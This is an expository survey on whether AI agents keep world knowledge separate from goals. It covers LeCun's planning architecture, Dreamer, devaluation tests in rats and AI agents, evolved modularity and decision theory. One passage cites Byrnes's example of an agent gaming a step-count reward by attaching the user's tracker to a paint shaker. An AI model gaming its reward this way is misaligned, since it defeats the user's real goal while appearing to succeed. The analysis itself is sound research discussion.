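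Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to calculate the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the network might base the reward on heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and if the user asks for help with Spanish, it might use exam results. The agent optimises these measurements, and feedback from the user gradually corrects how the network chooses and combines them. They note that one could still see the user's feedback as the single overall reward.

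Silver and Sutton also propose giving the agent a world model. Before a health assistant recommends a gym or a podcast, for example, it could predict how each would affect the user's sleep and heart rate. The agent would keep updating this model throughout its life to correct errors in its predictions. The proposal includes a world model, changing goals and continual learning, but it is less clear whether the model is separate from the goals, because the model also predicts reward. When the user's goal changes from fitness to learning Spanish, the agent can keep what it knows about the user's daily routine, but its reward predictions have to change. Silver and Sutton do not specify how the agent would keep this knowledge separate from its reward predictions.

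Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that future powerful AI will be reinforcement learning agents but disputes that this reward would steer them. An agent whose reward depends on recorded steps could attach the user's tracker to a paint shaker. The agent also chooses plans using a learned estimate of value, which can differ from the reward in unfamiliar situations, and a correction after the plan has run may come too late. These objections do not dispute the agent's competence, since an agent could have an excellent world model and still use it for a goal that nobody intended.

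According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the approach at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported seed round of about a billion dollars.

### How an agent is trained and what it contains

Much of the disagreement comes from treating a claim about training as a claim about the finished agent. Silver and colleagues say one reward could be enough to drive learning. This is compatible with the theorem on many goals, because if one reward did produce competence at many goals, the agent would have learned a world model in the process. Brooks disputes what an intelligent agent has to contain. Byrnes, and Vamplew and colleagues, mainly dispute the training, because they think one signal is a poor way to teach an agent everything it needs.

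The requirement that knowledge be separate from goals is harder to reconcile with a single reward. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles could learn a great deal about its world in a form that helps only with that task. Researchers could test for this by training an agent on one reward in a rich environment, then giving it an unrelated goal in the same environment and measuring how much new experience it needs compared with an untrained agent. If it needed almost none, one reward would have been enough to produce reusable knowledge, but if it needed nearly as much as the untrained agent, its abilities would have been tied to its original goal.

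## Agents built from a separate world model, goal and planner

Engineers can design an agent to take new goals by giving it a world model that predicts where each possible plan would lead, a goal that scores the predictions, and a planner that picks the plan with the best score. Such an agent is *factored*, meaning that engineers can replace one part and keep the others.

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sets out the cycle step by step. The agent estimates the current state of the world from its sensors and proposes a sequence of actions. Its world model predicts the states $s_1, \ldots, s_T$ that would follow. A cost function $C$ scores each of them, and the scores add up to the cost of the plan:

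$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t)$$

The agent adjusts the plan to lower this cost, runs the model again and repeats until it has a good plan. It then carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again. Control engineers have used this method, *model-predictive control*, for decades, but they have usually written the model and the cost function by hand. LeCun's agent learns the model and part of the cost function.

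Suppose the four-room robot is in the lobby and considers every plan of two moves. As before, a reward that comes one move later counts 0.9 times as much.

| Plan | Predicted rooms | Score for the dock | Score for the storeroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock-room door, then onwards | Dock room, storeroom | 1 | 0.9 |
| Dock-room door, then back | Dock room, lobby | 1 | 0 |
| Workshop door, then onwards | Workshop, storeroom | 0 | 0.9 |
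| Workshop door, then back | Workshop, lobby | 0 | 0 |

When a worker asks for the parcel, the robot reuses the predicted rooms and recomputes only the scores and its choice. If the worker adds that the dock-room floor is wet, the robot can subtract points from every plan that enters that room, and the route through the workshop then scores highest. If someone locks the door between the dock room and the storeroom, the prediction in the first row has to change, but the scoring rule stays the same.

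### LeCun's architecture, Dreamer and Holon

LeCun's architecture has a separate module for the goal, which adds up two kinds of cost:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The *intrinsic costs* $IC_i$ are built-in drives, such as avoiding damage or keeping the battery charged. LeCun keeps them fixed during learning to prevent the agent's behaviour from drifting. The *trainable costs* $TC_j$ predict future intrinsic costs, so the agent doesn't have to simulate everything far ahead. The *configurator* module sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$, which lets the agent switch to a new task or sub-goal.

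The separation is only partial, because the configurator also adjusts perception and the world model to the task. LeCun prefers one adjustable model to many specialised ones so that knowledge can carry over between tasks. But a model adjusted for the parcel errand could leave out something needed for the next errand. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, want representations of the world to be independent of the task, but also observe that decisions usually require only task-relevant details. The configurator would have to reconcile these aims, and Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to build and train it among the unsolved problems.

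Later work has concentrated on the world model. LeCun proposed a *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. One network turns each observation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and another predicts the next embedding from the current one and an action. The model doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the movement of leaves beside a road. Engineers can specify a goal by giving the agent a picture of the desired situation. The planner then looks for actions whose predicted embedding is close to that of the picture. The robot planner in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) works this way, using a model that learns without any reward. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, cites further work on planning at several levels of detail and on updating the model while planning.

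These models are hard to inspect. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) points out that a JEPA produces no readable picture of what it predicts, and that software can't interpret its embeddings without being trained to use them.

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues, including LeCun, say in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) that the ability of these models to support planning "remains limited". Two positions on either side of a wall might have similar embeddings even though the route between them is long. The researchers therefore train the embeddings so that the distance between two of them approximates how hard it is to get from one to the other. This improved planning on simple control tasks, but it did so by building information about reaching goals into the world model, which makes the model less separate from the goal.

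The Dreamer agents use a world model mainly to train a policy. An earlier agent, PlaNet, searched for an action at every step. DreamerV2 instead learned a policy and values from its model's predictions, as *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) explains. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the world model of the next version, DreamerV3, learns to predict the reward, the next hidden state and whether the episode will continue. The reward therefore affects what both the model and the policy learn.

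Dreamer 4 separates these components further. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train its model to predict video of the game Minecraft, without any reward. The training data was 2,500 hours of human play with recorded mouse and keyboard actions, according to an updated version of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Hafner and colleagues then add task descriptions and also train the network to predict rewards and the players' actions. Finally, they train the policy inside the model, changing only the parts that compute the policy and values.

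The network's layout also keeps information about the task out of the predictions, while letting the parts that compute rewards and actions use information about the predicted world. Otherwise, a model given the task of finding a diamond might learn that diamonds tend to appear in videos of that task, whatever the player does. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, after learning only from recorded play.

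The middle phase could still let the reward influence the model. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) tests this in a reproduction of Dreamer 4 by training two copies of the model for 30,000 more steps, one with reward and one without. The two copies did not differ significantly across 200 tasks. Dreamer 4's model therefore appears to be largely independent of reward, but the agent still acts from a stored policy. For a new goal, it would need a way to predict the new reward and another round of practice inside the model, but not necessarily new experience of the game.

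Holon, the "work on command" system of Steunebrink and colleagues, replans whenever its knowledge or goals change. When a prediction fails, Holon repairs the knowledge that produced it. Its model covers its own abilities, such as battery life and lifting capacity, and it has to balance plan quality against the deadline. Steunebrink and colleagues also want Holon to reason about a plan's parts to prove that the plan is safe, for example that a robot will never enter a forbidden area of a factory. Holon's design separates knowledge from goals more strictly than LeCun's architecture or Dreamer, but the paper reports no experiments.

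### Changing what an outcome is worth

An agent's design doesn't show whether it can use its knowledge for a new goal. Psychologists test this by letting an animal learn, changing what an outcome is worth to it, and checking whether its behaviour changes without further practice. A robot with a table of Q-values would fail this test, because it could correct the old values only by making new trips.

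In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran an early version of this test in which an outcome became more valuable. Hungry rats went through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day. The third group showed little sign of learning until then, but the day after first finding food, they made about as few errors as the rats that had always found it. One rewarded run is unlikely to explain this, since the always-rewarded rats had improved gradually over many runs. The rats in the third group seem to have learned the maze while wandering through it without food, and used this knowledge once they had a reason to. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

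*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that a test of latent learning in AI needs a matched agent without the earlier experience. The always-fed rats in Tolman and Honzik's experiment partly served as such a control early in their training, when they too had been rewarded only once or twice but had not explored the maze.

In later experiments, researchers made an outcome lose its value. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual design. Rats learn to press a lever for food pellets, with moderate or extensive training. For half of the rats, experimenters then make the pellets unattractive by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness. The other half go through the same procedure with a different food. Pressing the lever produces nothing in the test that follows, so the rats can't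 learn during the test that it brings food they no longer want.

In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, for example, rats received 40 free portions of the food on each of three days, followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. A day after the last session, they had access to the lever for ten minutes, but pressing it produced no food. The experimenters later let them earn the food again to check that the treatment had worked.

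After moderate training, rats press less for food that has lost its value, but after extensive training they usually keep pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits this discovery to Adams. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* found that the change can happen quickly in a task where the appearance of the lever starts each trial. The 13 rats tested pressed less for the devalued food after one training session, but soon became insensitive to its loss of value as training continued.

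An animal can know that it dislikes a food and still work for it. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had become ill after eating sucrose pellets ate far fewer of them. But in a test without food, they pressed the lever as often as rats that had not been ill. They pressed less only when pressing produced pellets again, so like the robot with its Q-values, they had to experience the bad result before they changed their behaviour.

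So the same animal can pass the test early in training and fail it later. Whether its knowledge guides an action depends partly on how long it has practised that action. However, *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies, actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that if the treatment in a human experiment does not devalue the outcome enough, people may keep working for a reward they still want, and experimenters may mistake this for a habit.

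*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* reports a similar test with 24 people, who played a thief searching buildings for money. From a starting point, they chose one of two actions, each leading to a different place, where they chose again and collected a reward. They then experienced new rewards in the second part of the route only. When they returned to the start, they could make the best first choice only by combining the new rewards with what they knew about where each action led. Each person played four rounds, only some of which required a different first choice. The researchers conclude that the brain helps prepare such choices by replaying earlier experiences during rest, which would mean that people do some of their planning before they need it.

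A related experiment in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* separates a change of goal from a change in the world. People first learned two sequences of three stimuli, each ending in a different reward. The experimenters then swapped either the rewards or the last stimuli, and asked people which starting point they now preferred.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, gave AI agents a devaluation test. A simulated arm could reach either of two targets, one worth 4 and the other worth 2. Once the agents had learned to reach the better target, the researchers cut its reward to 1 and confined their further training to a small area around it. An agent that combined the new reward with its old knowledge would then choose the other target from almost everywhere outside that area. PlaNet and DreamerV2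 did not do this, although both had learned world models. MuZero had already failed an earlier version of the test.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed because they predicted rewards badly after the change. They learned from a store of past experience. If the old experience was left in, they kept overestimating the reward at the first target. If the researchers cleared it, they learned the new reward but made wrong predictions for places they had not visited recently. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports the same failure in standard PlaNet and Dreamer agents. The test was harder than giving the robot a new errand, because nobody told the agents that the reward had changed.

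Wan and colleagues also compared three simple model-based agents in a small grid. All three learned the original task equally well, but only one adapted when the reward near the target was lowered. It had a model of single moves and updated the values of squares all over the grid. The second agent updated only the value of the square it was on, so the lower reward did not affect its choices elsewhere in the grid. The third predicted two moves ahead, and its predictions assumed that it would keep behaving as it had under the old reward. So success at one task doesn't show whether an agent can use its knowledge for another, even if the agent has a separate world model.

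### What separation costs

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that agents have good reason to give up some of this separation. The title refers to the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an intelligent system could have almost any goal. Millidge accepts that engineers could build an agent for any goal, but thinks one that can switch between arbitrary goals while it runs needs a lot of computation. Many agents avoid planning at every step by storing the results of planning in policies or value functions, which are faster to use but depend on the reward. Some also discard knowledge that their current reward does not require.

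A building with two doors in every room allows 1,024 plans of ten moves. A planner can avoid checking all of them by working backwards from the goal, but it has to repeat the work for each new goal, whereas a stored policy needs only one lookup. The robot needs eight stored values to reach the dock and 32 to reach any of the four rooms, but a model with eight entries, one for where each door leads, is enough to plan all these trips. Separating the model, goal and planner is therefore most useful when goals vary, and stored policies are better for a few tasks that recur often.

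LeCun's design combines the two. He calls planning "onerous" and proposes training a policy to imitate the planner's choices, so the agent can handle familiar tasks without planning. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models habits in animals as a similar compromise between fast responses and accurate planning. If that model is right, a rat that fails the devaluation test after long practice may still know what the lever produces but no longer use that knowledge before pressing it.

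One reader of Millidge's essay suggests that large models trained on varied data are an intermediate case. They can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, which includes most goals people would have. This falls short of arbitrary goals but would be flexible enough for many purposes.

Another drawback is that errors in the world model can accumulate over a long plan. If each prediction has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, a chain of ten predictions has about a 60% chance of being entirely right and a chain of twenty about 36%. Hafner and colleagues found that small errors can accumulate in this way when a model generates long videos, and they changed what Dreamer 4's network predicts to prevent it. An agent can also limit the damage by planning again after each action, since each new plan starts from what actually happened.

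Replanning helps less when the planner exploits errors in the model. Suppose a robot can choose from 20 routes, and for each one its model has an independent 5% chance of showing a shortcut that doesn't exist. A route chosen at random will probably be fine. But the planner looks for the shortest route, so it will choose one with an imaginary shortcut if there is any, and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. With 100 routes it is over 99%, so a more thorough search makes the problem worse. Unless the robot corrects its model after finding that the shortcut doesn't exist, its next plan may send it back to the same place. A policy learned from real trips avoids this problem because an imaginary shortcut never earns a reward.

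### Planning compared with learned policies

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a JEPA-based planner called PLDM with five model-free methods. All six learned from recordings of movement that contained no rewards. In one environment, a dot had to pass through a door in the wall between two rooms and reach a randomly chosen point within 200 steps. The methods trained on 3 million recorded steps, either of good quality or with every trip through the door left out.

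| Method | Success with good data | Success without trips through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96% | 26% |
| GCIQL | 94% | 22% |
| CRL | 89% | 15% |
| GCBC | 86% | 8% |
| PLDM (planner) | 80% | 34% |

The planner did worse than the other methods when the data was good. When the recordings contained no trips through the door, it beat the four goal-conditioned methods, but HILP still succeeded every time. HILP learns embeddings in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and it learns a policy for moving in any direction among those embeddings. It has no model that predicts the result of each action, so an agent can acquire reusable knowledge without such a model.

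The researchers then gave the agents a new task, avoiding a pursuer, without further training. They changed the planner only by reversing the sign of its goal, so that it chose actions expected to take the agent away from the pursuer. They compared it only with HILP, because the other four methods can only be given places to reach, not places to avoid. The planner escaped more often than HILP and kept further from the pursuer. This is direct evidence that a factored agent can take a new goal, but it comes from a comparison with one rival method, and the new goal was the opposite of the old one.

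The planner's advantage was clearer in unfamiliar mazes. All six methods could master a single maze, but when Sobal and colleagues trained them on several layouts and tested them on others, the planner did best, even with only five training layouts, while the other methods struggled. The agents saw each maze from above, so the planner could apply what it had learned about walls to new layouts.

All of these tasks were simple navigation, and Sobal and colleagues do not know whether the results would hold for physical robots. PLDM was also difficult to train. *LeWorldModel* (2026), a later paper on JEPA planners, attributes this to PLDM's seven-part training objective. The planner took about 100 times as long to test as the model-free methods. For tasks that need quick responses, Sobal and colleagues suggest using the planner to train a policy. The agent would then be faster at familiar tasks,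 but it would still need the planner for tasks the policy does not cover.

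## Whether varied goals make knowledge modular

Engineers can design an agent with a separate world model. Separation might also arise on its own if the agent's goals keep changing but have parts in common. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon reported in 2005 that this happens in simulated evolution.

Animals have distinct organs, while simulated evolution usually produces tangled networks that nobody can divide into parts. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, the simulated networks are tangled because non-modular solutions are far more numerous and usually perform better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because some new link between the modules will almost always improve performance.

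### Circuits and an eight-pixel retina

Kashtan and Alon first evolved four-input circuits made of simple logic gates. One goal was to detect whether the first two inputs differed *and* the last two differed. The other goal replaced "and" with "or". Both goals require the same two comparisons and differ only in how the circuit combines them.

They also evolved small neural networks that looked at a grid four pixels wide and two high. The left half could contain one kind of pattern and the right half another. Under the fixed goal "left and right", the networks did not divide into clear modules. When the goal alternated every few generations between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two modules' outputs. After each switch, only the final part had to change, so the population adapted quickly. Goals that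 changed without sharing sub-problems did not make the networks modular.

The proposed mechanism is that shortcuts that help with one goal become a disadvantage when the goal switches. A link between the two sides might help when the goal is "and" but cause errors when it becomes "or". A network that keeps the sides separate loses that small advantage but has less to change at the next switch.

The two pattern detectors serve either goal, and only the final part depends on which one applies, which looks like a separation of knowledge from goals. But the networks never received the goal as an input, so evolution had to rewire them at every switch. A robot with a goal-conditioned policy doesn't need rewiring when a worker sends it to the storeroom, so it might not be under the same pressure to become modular. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes a mechanism that is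 closer to the robot's case and doesn't require fluctuating goals. In this mechanism, one set of genes has to produce different patterns of activity in different conditions, and modularity arises because it lets a new pattern evolve without disrupting the old ones.

To measure modularity, Kashtan and Alon compared the number of links inside modules with the number expected by chance:

$$Q = \sum_s \left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

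Here $L$ is the number of links in the network, $l_s$ is the number inside module $s$, and $d_s$ counts the link ends attached to its nodes. Two triangles joined by one link have seven links, three in each triangle and one between them, so $Q = 2(3/7 - 1/4) = 0.36$. Adding two more links between the triangles lowers $Q$ to 0.17. A computer searches for the division into modules with the highest $Q$, and researchers then adjust that score by comparing it with the scores of randomly linked networks.

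This measure doesn't reflect what the links do. If two strong links between modules cancel each other out, the modules exchange nothing, but the score still counts both links.

### Attempts to reproduce the effect

In 2022, a team at the AI Safety Camp, mentored by John Wentworth, studied when modularity arises in systems produced by optimisers. Their post *Introduction* reports that they mostly failed to replicate the retina experiment. Their networks did not become modular under either fixed or alternating goals, whatever mutation rate, population size or selection strategy they tried. They had not exactly copied Kashtan and Alon's method for choosing parents, and had not yet tried the logic circuits, but they argued that an effect as general as the 2005 paper suggested should survive small changes in the set-up.

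Other researchers have also found that changing goals produce modularity only under some conditions. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only when goals change at certain frequencies, and that some types of network do not show it at all. In simulations of gene networks that switched between targets, *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* found no increase in modularity for any combination of parameters. This was true even when only half of the target changed, and not just when the whole target changed and left nothing to reuse.

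There is some supporting evidence from nature. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* set out to test whether bacteria in more variable environments have more modular metabolisms, and *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* reports that they tend to. This is a correlation, and the second paper suggests that the mechanism it proposes might also explain it.

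The Safety Camp team had expected modularity to help because it shrinks the search. If a change of goal affects one module containing a tenth of a network's parameters, the optimiser has a tenth as many to adjust. After the failed replication, they realised that some tangled networks happen to need even fewer changes for one particular switch between goals, and that an experiment repeating the same switch thousands of times may select those networks. They suggested drawing the goals at random from a large set with the same sub-problems, so that the same goal rarely or never recurs. They had not yet ruled out the simpler explanation that their simulation could not find modular solutions at all.

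All these networks evolved by mutation and selection, whereas modern neural networks learn by gradient descent. One reader of the project's posts tried the team's suggestion in a network trained by gradient descent. The network's input was two handwritten digits side by side. One version had to output their sum, $x + y$, and the other had to output $ax + by$, where the whole numbers $a$ and $b$ changed at random every ten passes through the data. The reader then replaced one digit and measured how much the network's internal activity changed. If the network had a separate module for each digit, much of the activity should stay the same. The average change was 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varied goals, about 20% less.

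That is a small effect from about four runs of each version, and the reader was not satisfied with the measure. The choice of measure can change the result. Researchers who had reported modularity in ordinary trained networks repeated their experiments with a different measure and found no more modularity than chance would produce.

The team also proposed an experiment more directly relevant to the requirement. An agent in a small two-dimensional world would have to pursue many objectives that all relied on the same navigation skills. If varied goals produce modules, the agent might develop a "goal module" that each objective fits into. The team described the experiment as a vague idea that was many months away.

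### Connection costs and noise

Networks can also become modular without any change of goal. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found that networks selected both for performance and for having few or short connections evolved to be significantly more modular than networks selected for performance alone. According to the Safety Camp team, the task was the same retina problem with the goal fixed at "left and right", and the networks split into the same two modules that Kashtan and Alon had found. When the goal then switched once to "or", the modular networks adapted faster than the non-modular ones.

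This reverses cause and effect in the 2005 explanation. Modularity evolves because selection penalizes connections, and the ability to adapt to a new goal is a by-product. The single switch was also a better test of adaptability than Kashtan and Alon's repeated switches, because the networks had not evolved under earlier switches.

Penalties in gradient descent can have a similar effect. The forum post *regularization causes modularity causes generalization* argues that regularisation, meaning training methods that discourage needlessly complicated solutions, makes networks modular and that modularity helps them generalise. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that networks trained with a penalty derived from a model of noise develop modular connections. It finds that modularity makes these networks more robust and better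 at handling new combinations of familiar elements.

But a network can be modular without keeping its goals in one module and its knowledge of the world in another. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) trained reinforcement learning agents on navigation tasks with a penalty on connections. As the penalty increased, the networks split into two modules, one for each direction of movement. This split appeared consistently in two of the three tasks. In the third, some networks also disconnected one of their actions.

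The penalty produced modules that divided the networks by direction of movement. When the researchers increased it further, the networks relied increasingly on information about the goal, until they used no other information about their surroundings. At a still higher penalty, performance collapsed. An agent that uses only information about the goal would be worse at taking on new goals, even though its wiring looks more orderly.

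### What Nayebi's corollary establishes

Nayebi's selection theorems include a corollary about modularity, "Informational modularity from block-structured tests". It builds on the memory theorem, under which an agent with low regret can't confuse histories that call for opposite bets.

Suppose that the tests an agent faces fall into $K$ blocks with no test in common. For the four-room robot, one block might be about doors and another about its battery. A test drawn at random comes from block $i$ with probability $p_i > 0$. The agent's bets depend on its history only through its memory $M$. Now draw a pair of histories that end with the same observation, and a test from block $i$. Let $q_i$ be the probability that $M$ is the same after both histories even though the test has a chance of at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$ of succeeding after the first and at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$ after the second,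 for some $\gamma$ between 0 and ½. Then Nayebi proves that for every block

$$q_i \;\le\; \frac{2\,\bar\delta}{p_i\, c(\gamma)}, \qquad c(\gamma) = \frac{4\gamma}{1 + 2\gamma}$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the agent's average regret over the pairs of histories and all the tests. As the regret approaches zero, such confusions disappear in every block. The proof applies the memory theorem to one block at a time. Regret can't be negative, so the average regret within a block is at most $\bar\delta / p_i$.

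Suppose the regret is 1% and tests are 90% likely to succeed after one history and 10% likely after the other, so $\gamma = 0.4$. If half of all tests are about doors, the robot can confuse the histories in at most 4.5% of draws from that block. If only one test in twenty is about doors, the limit rises to 45%. An agent can therefore do well overall while remembering little about a subject that few tests cover.

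The corollary requires memory to keep the distinctions that each block needs, but not to store them separately. Suppose the robot has to remember whether the door is locked and whether its battery is low. It could store a single number from 1 to 4, one for each combination. This memory meets the condition for both blocks perfectly, yet no part of it represents the door alone. Different blocks can also need the same information. If the robot's delivery tests and cleaning tests both depend on whether the door is locked, one bit can serve both.

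In the discussion, Nayebi goes further and predicts "modular specialization" as capable systems develop, calling it one of the "inevitable structural consequences of task competence". That does not follow if specialisation means separate components. The corollary concerns the information in an agent's memory, and the example of the number from 1 to 4 shows that a perfect agent can store this information mixed together. The blocks are also groups of predictions about the world, so even a memory with a separate part for each block would not have a separate part for the agent's goal.

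### Knowledge and reasoning in language models

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* that current language models don't learn to reason separately from particular knowledge, so they reason badly when the same problem appears in an unfamiliar form.

Their test uses two esoteric programming languages, which people designed to be strange rather than useful. Brainfuck has eight commands that move along a tape of memory cells and change them. In Befunge, the program is a two-dimensional grid, and execution can travel across it in any direction. Both can express any algorithm that Python can. The prompt gave each of six models the complete rules of the language and worked examples, then asked for simple programs. The general-purpose model GPT-4o and o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason by reinforcement learning, had these success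 rates:

| Task | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck: print a two-letter word (ten examples) | 13% | 65% |
| Brainfuck: copy five characters | 0% | 95% |
| Brainfuck: sort five items | 0% | 1% |
| Befunge: print a two-letter word (ten examples) | 100% | 93% |
| Befunge: Fibonacci numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Befunge: factorial | 0% | 0% |

The six models averaged about 12% in Brainfuck and 29% in Befunge. Since they could solve the same problems in Python, Han and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned the algorithms in a form that transfers.

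Another explanation is that these languages are hard to write in. Sorting a list in Brainfuck takes a long string of commands, and one mistake can ruin the result. Han and colleagues did not compare the models with human programmers. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave newer models 80 problems in each of five esoteric languages. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but none solved more than 11.2% in any esoteric language, even with up to five rounds of feedback from running their programs.

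Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), then let models work as agents, with files, a command line and unlimited trial runs. In four of the five languages, GPT-5.4 solved an average of 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. For Brainfuck and Befunge, the models often wrote a Python program that generated the code, then tested and corrected that program. When the researchers banned this method, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29, and Opus's fell from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4 did almost as well when it wrote the generating program in JavaScript or Rust instead of Python.

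These agents could therefore apply what they knew about algorithms to an unfamiliar language, which Han and colleagues' results had made look unlikely. But they did it best by working through a language they already knew. This fits a weaker version of the argument, in which a model's skill is tied to familiar forms but the model can get around this by translating. Weaker agents did not find this method on their own, and written advice hardly helped them. A small library of Python helper code raised the number of Brainfuck problems Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved from 12 to 64, but left Haiku 4.5 near the bottom.

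Han and colleagues propose a remedy with three parts. Developers would train models to reason by reinforcement learning before training them to imitate human text. Because random exploration in ordinary language would almost never find a solution, this training would begin with artificial tasks that use a small vocabulary. Finally, the model would keep its knowledge in an external memory and reason over only a little of it at a time, learning what to retrieve and what to store. The short context would give it fewer accidental patterns to exploit.

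They tested the training order on a small Go board. A network trained only by reinforcement learning won 66% of games against one that had first imitated expert players, and 92% when a stricter penalty kept the second network close to its imitations. They note that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both could reach the same optimal play. In a second test, a small language model had to pick out perpendicular vectors. Reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy on new questions from 89% to 93%. When supervised training on answers came first, accuracy fell to 80%, although the model answered every training question correctly. Both results support learning by reward over learning from finished answers, but neither experiment tests the external memory, the part of the remedy that would separate knowledge from reasoning.

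Han and colleagues also discuss the view that knowledge and reasoning can't be separated. Someone who reads that a man poured very hot coffee into a cup will probably picture porcelain rather than metal, and it is hard to tell whether they are remembering an association or making an inference about heat. Han and colleagues accept that an agent may store the results of reasoning it often repeats, but they want it to be able to reason from scratch when necessary.

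Even if their remedy worked, it would not separate knowledge from goals. A robot could keep its floor plan in an external memory and search it with a general reasoning module, yet record only the corridors that matter for reaching its dock. Its knowledge would be separate from its reasoning but still shaped by one goal. Another robot could use a single network that accepts any destination as input but stores the floor plan and the route-finding in the same weights. It could take on a new errand at once, but its engineers would have no separate map to correct when someone locked a door.

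## Telling an agent's goals apart from its knowledge

If a robot keeps its floor plan and its goals in separate modules, its engineers can inspect each one. Someone who sees only the robot's choices has a harder task, because every choice depends on both. Suppose the four-room robot takes the long way round from the dock room to the storeroom. It may believe that the direct door is locked, or it may believe that the door is open and want to avoid waking the night guard. The theorem on many goals avoids this problem because the observer sets the goals and has to infer only the model. Decision theorists have studied what an observer can infer from choices without knowing either the goals or the model.

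### Beliefs and values in Savage's theory

Savage's 1954 theorem starts from preferences among *acts*. An act specifies an outcome $f(s)$ for every state $s$ that the world might be in. If the preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, there are probabilities $p$ and utilities $u$ such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher value of

$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(f(s))$$

As the theorem is usually stated, only one set of probabilities fits the agent's choices, and the utilities are fixed apart from the choice of zero and unit. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) shows that this holds only if an outcome is worth the same in every state. Without that assumption, an observer can replace the probabilities $p$ with almost any other probabilities $q$ and multiply the utilities in each state $s$ by $p(s)/q(s)$. Every choice stays the same because the product of probability and utility in each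 state doesn't change.

A robot may act as if a door is 80% likely to be open and a delivery is worth 1 whether the door is open or locked. It would make the same choices if it thought the door was 50% likely to be open and valued a delivery at 1.6 when the door is open and 0.4 when it is locked. An observer could describe all agents that satisfy Savage's axioms as having identical beliefs, with every state equally likely, and attribute all the differences in their behaviour to their values. Two of the axioms are meant to exclude utilities that vary with the state, but they exclude only some of them. Baccelli adds that no stricter axiom about choices could exclude the rest.

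The observer therefore has to decide which outcomes have constant value. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show in *State-Dependent Utilities* that each choice can lead to a different "unique" probability. Suppose a euro will be worth either one dollar or two, and an agent is indifferent between a dollar paid only in the first case and a dollar paid only in the second. If a dollar has constant value, the agent thinks the two cases are equally likely. The same agent values a euro paid only in the second case twice as much as a euro paid only in the first, so if a euro has constant value, the agent thinks the second case is twice as likely.

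Despite this ambiguity, an observer can learn more about an agent's values than about its beliefs. Baccelli notes that in every state the agent considers possible, all the alternative descriptions give the same ranking of outcomes and the same relative differences in value between them. For example, an observer can learn that the robot prefers a delivery to a delay without learning how likely it thinks the door is to be open.

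### The same preferences with different probabilities

Savage's theory requires an agent to have preferences about acts it considers impossible. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it doesn't. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a framework in the 1960s that avoids this requirement. In their framework, the agent has preferences among propositions, such as "the parcel arrives today", including propositions about its own actions. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

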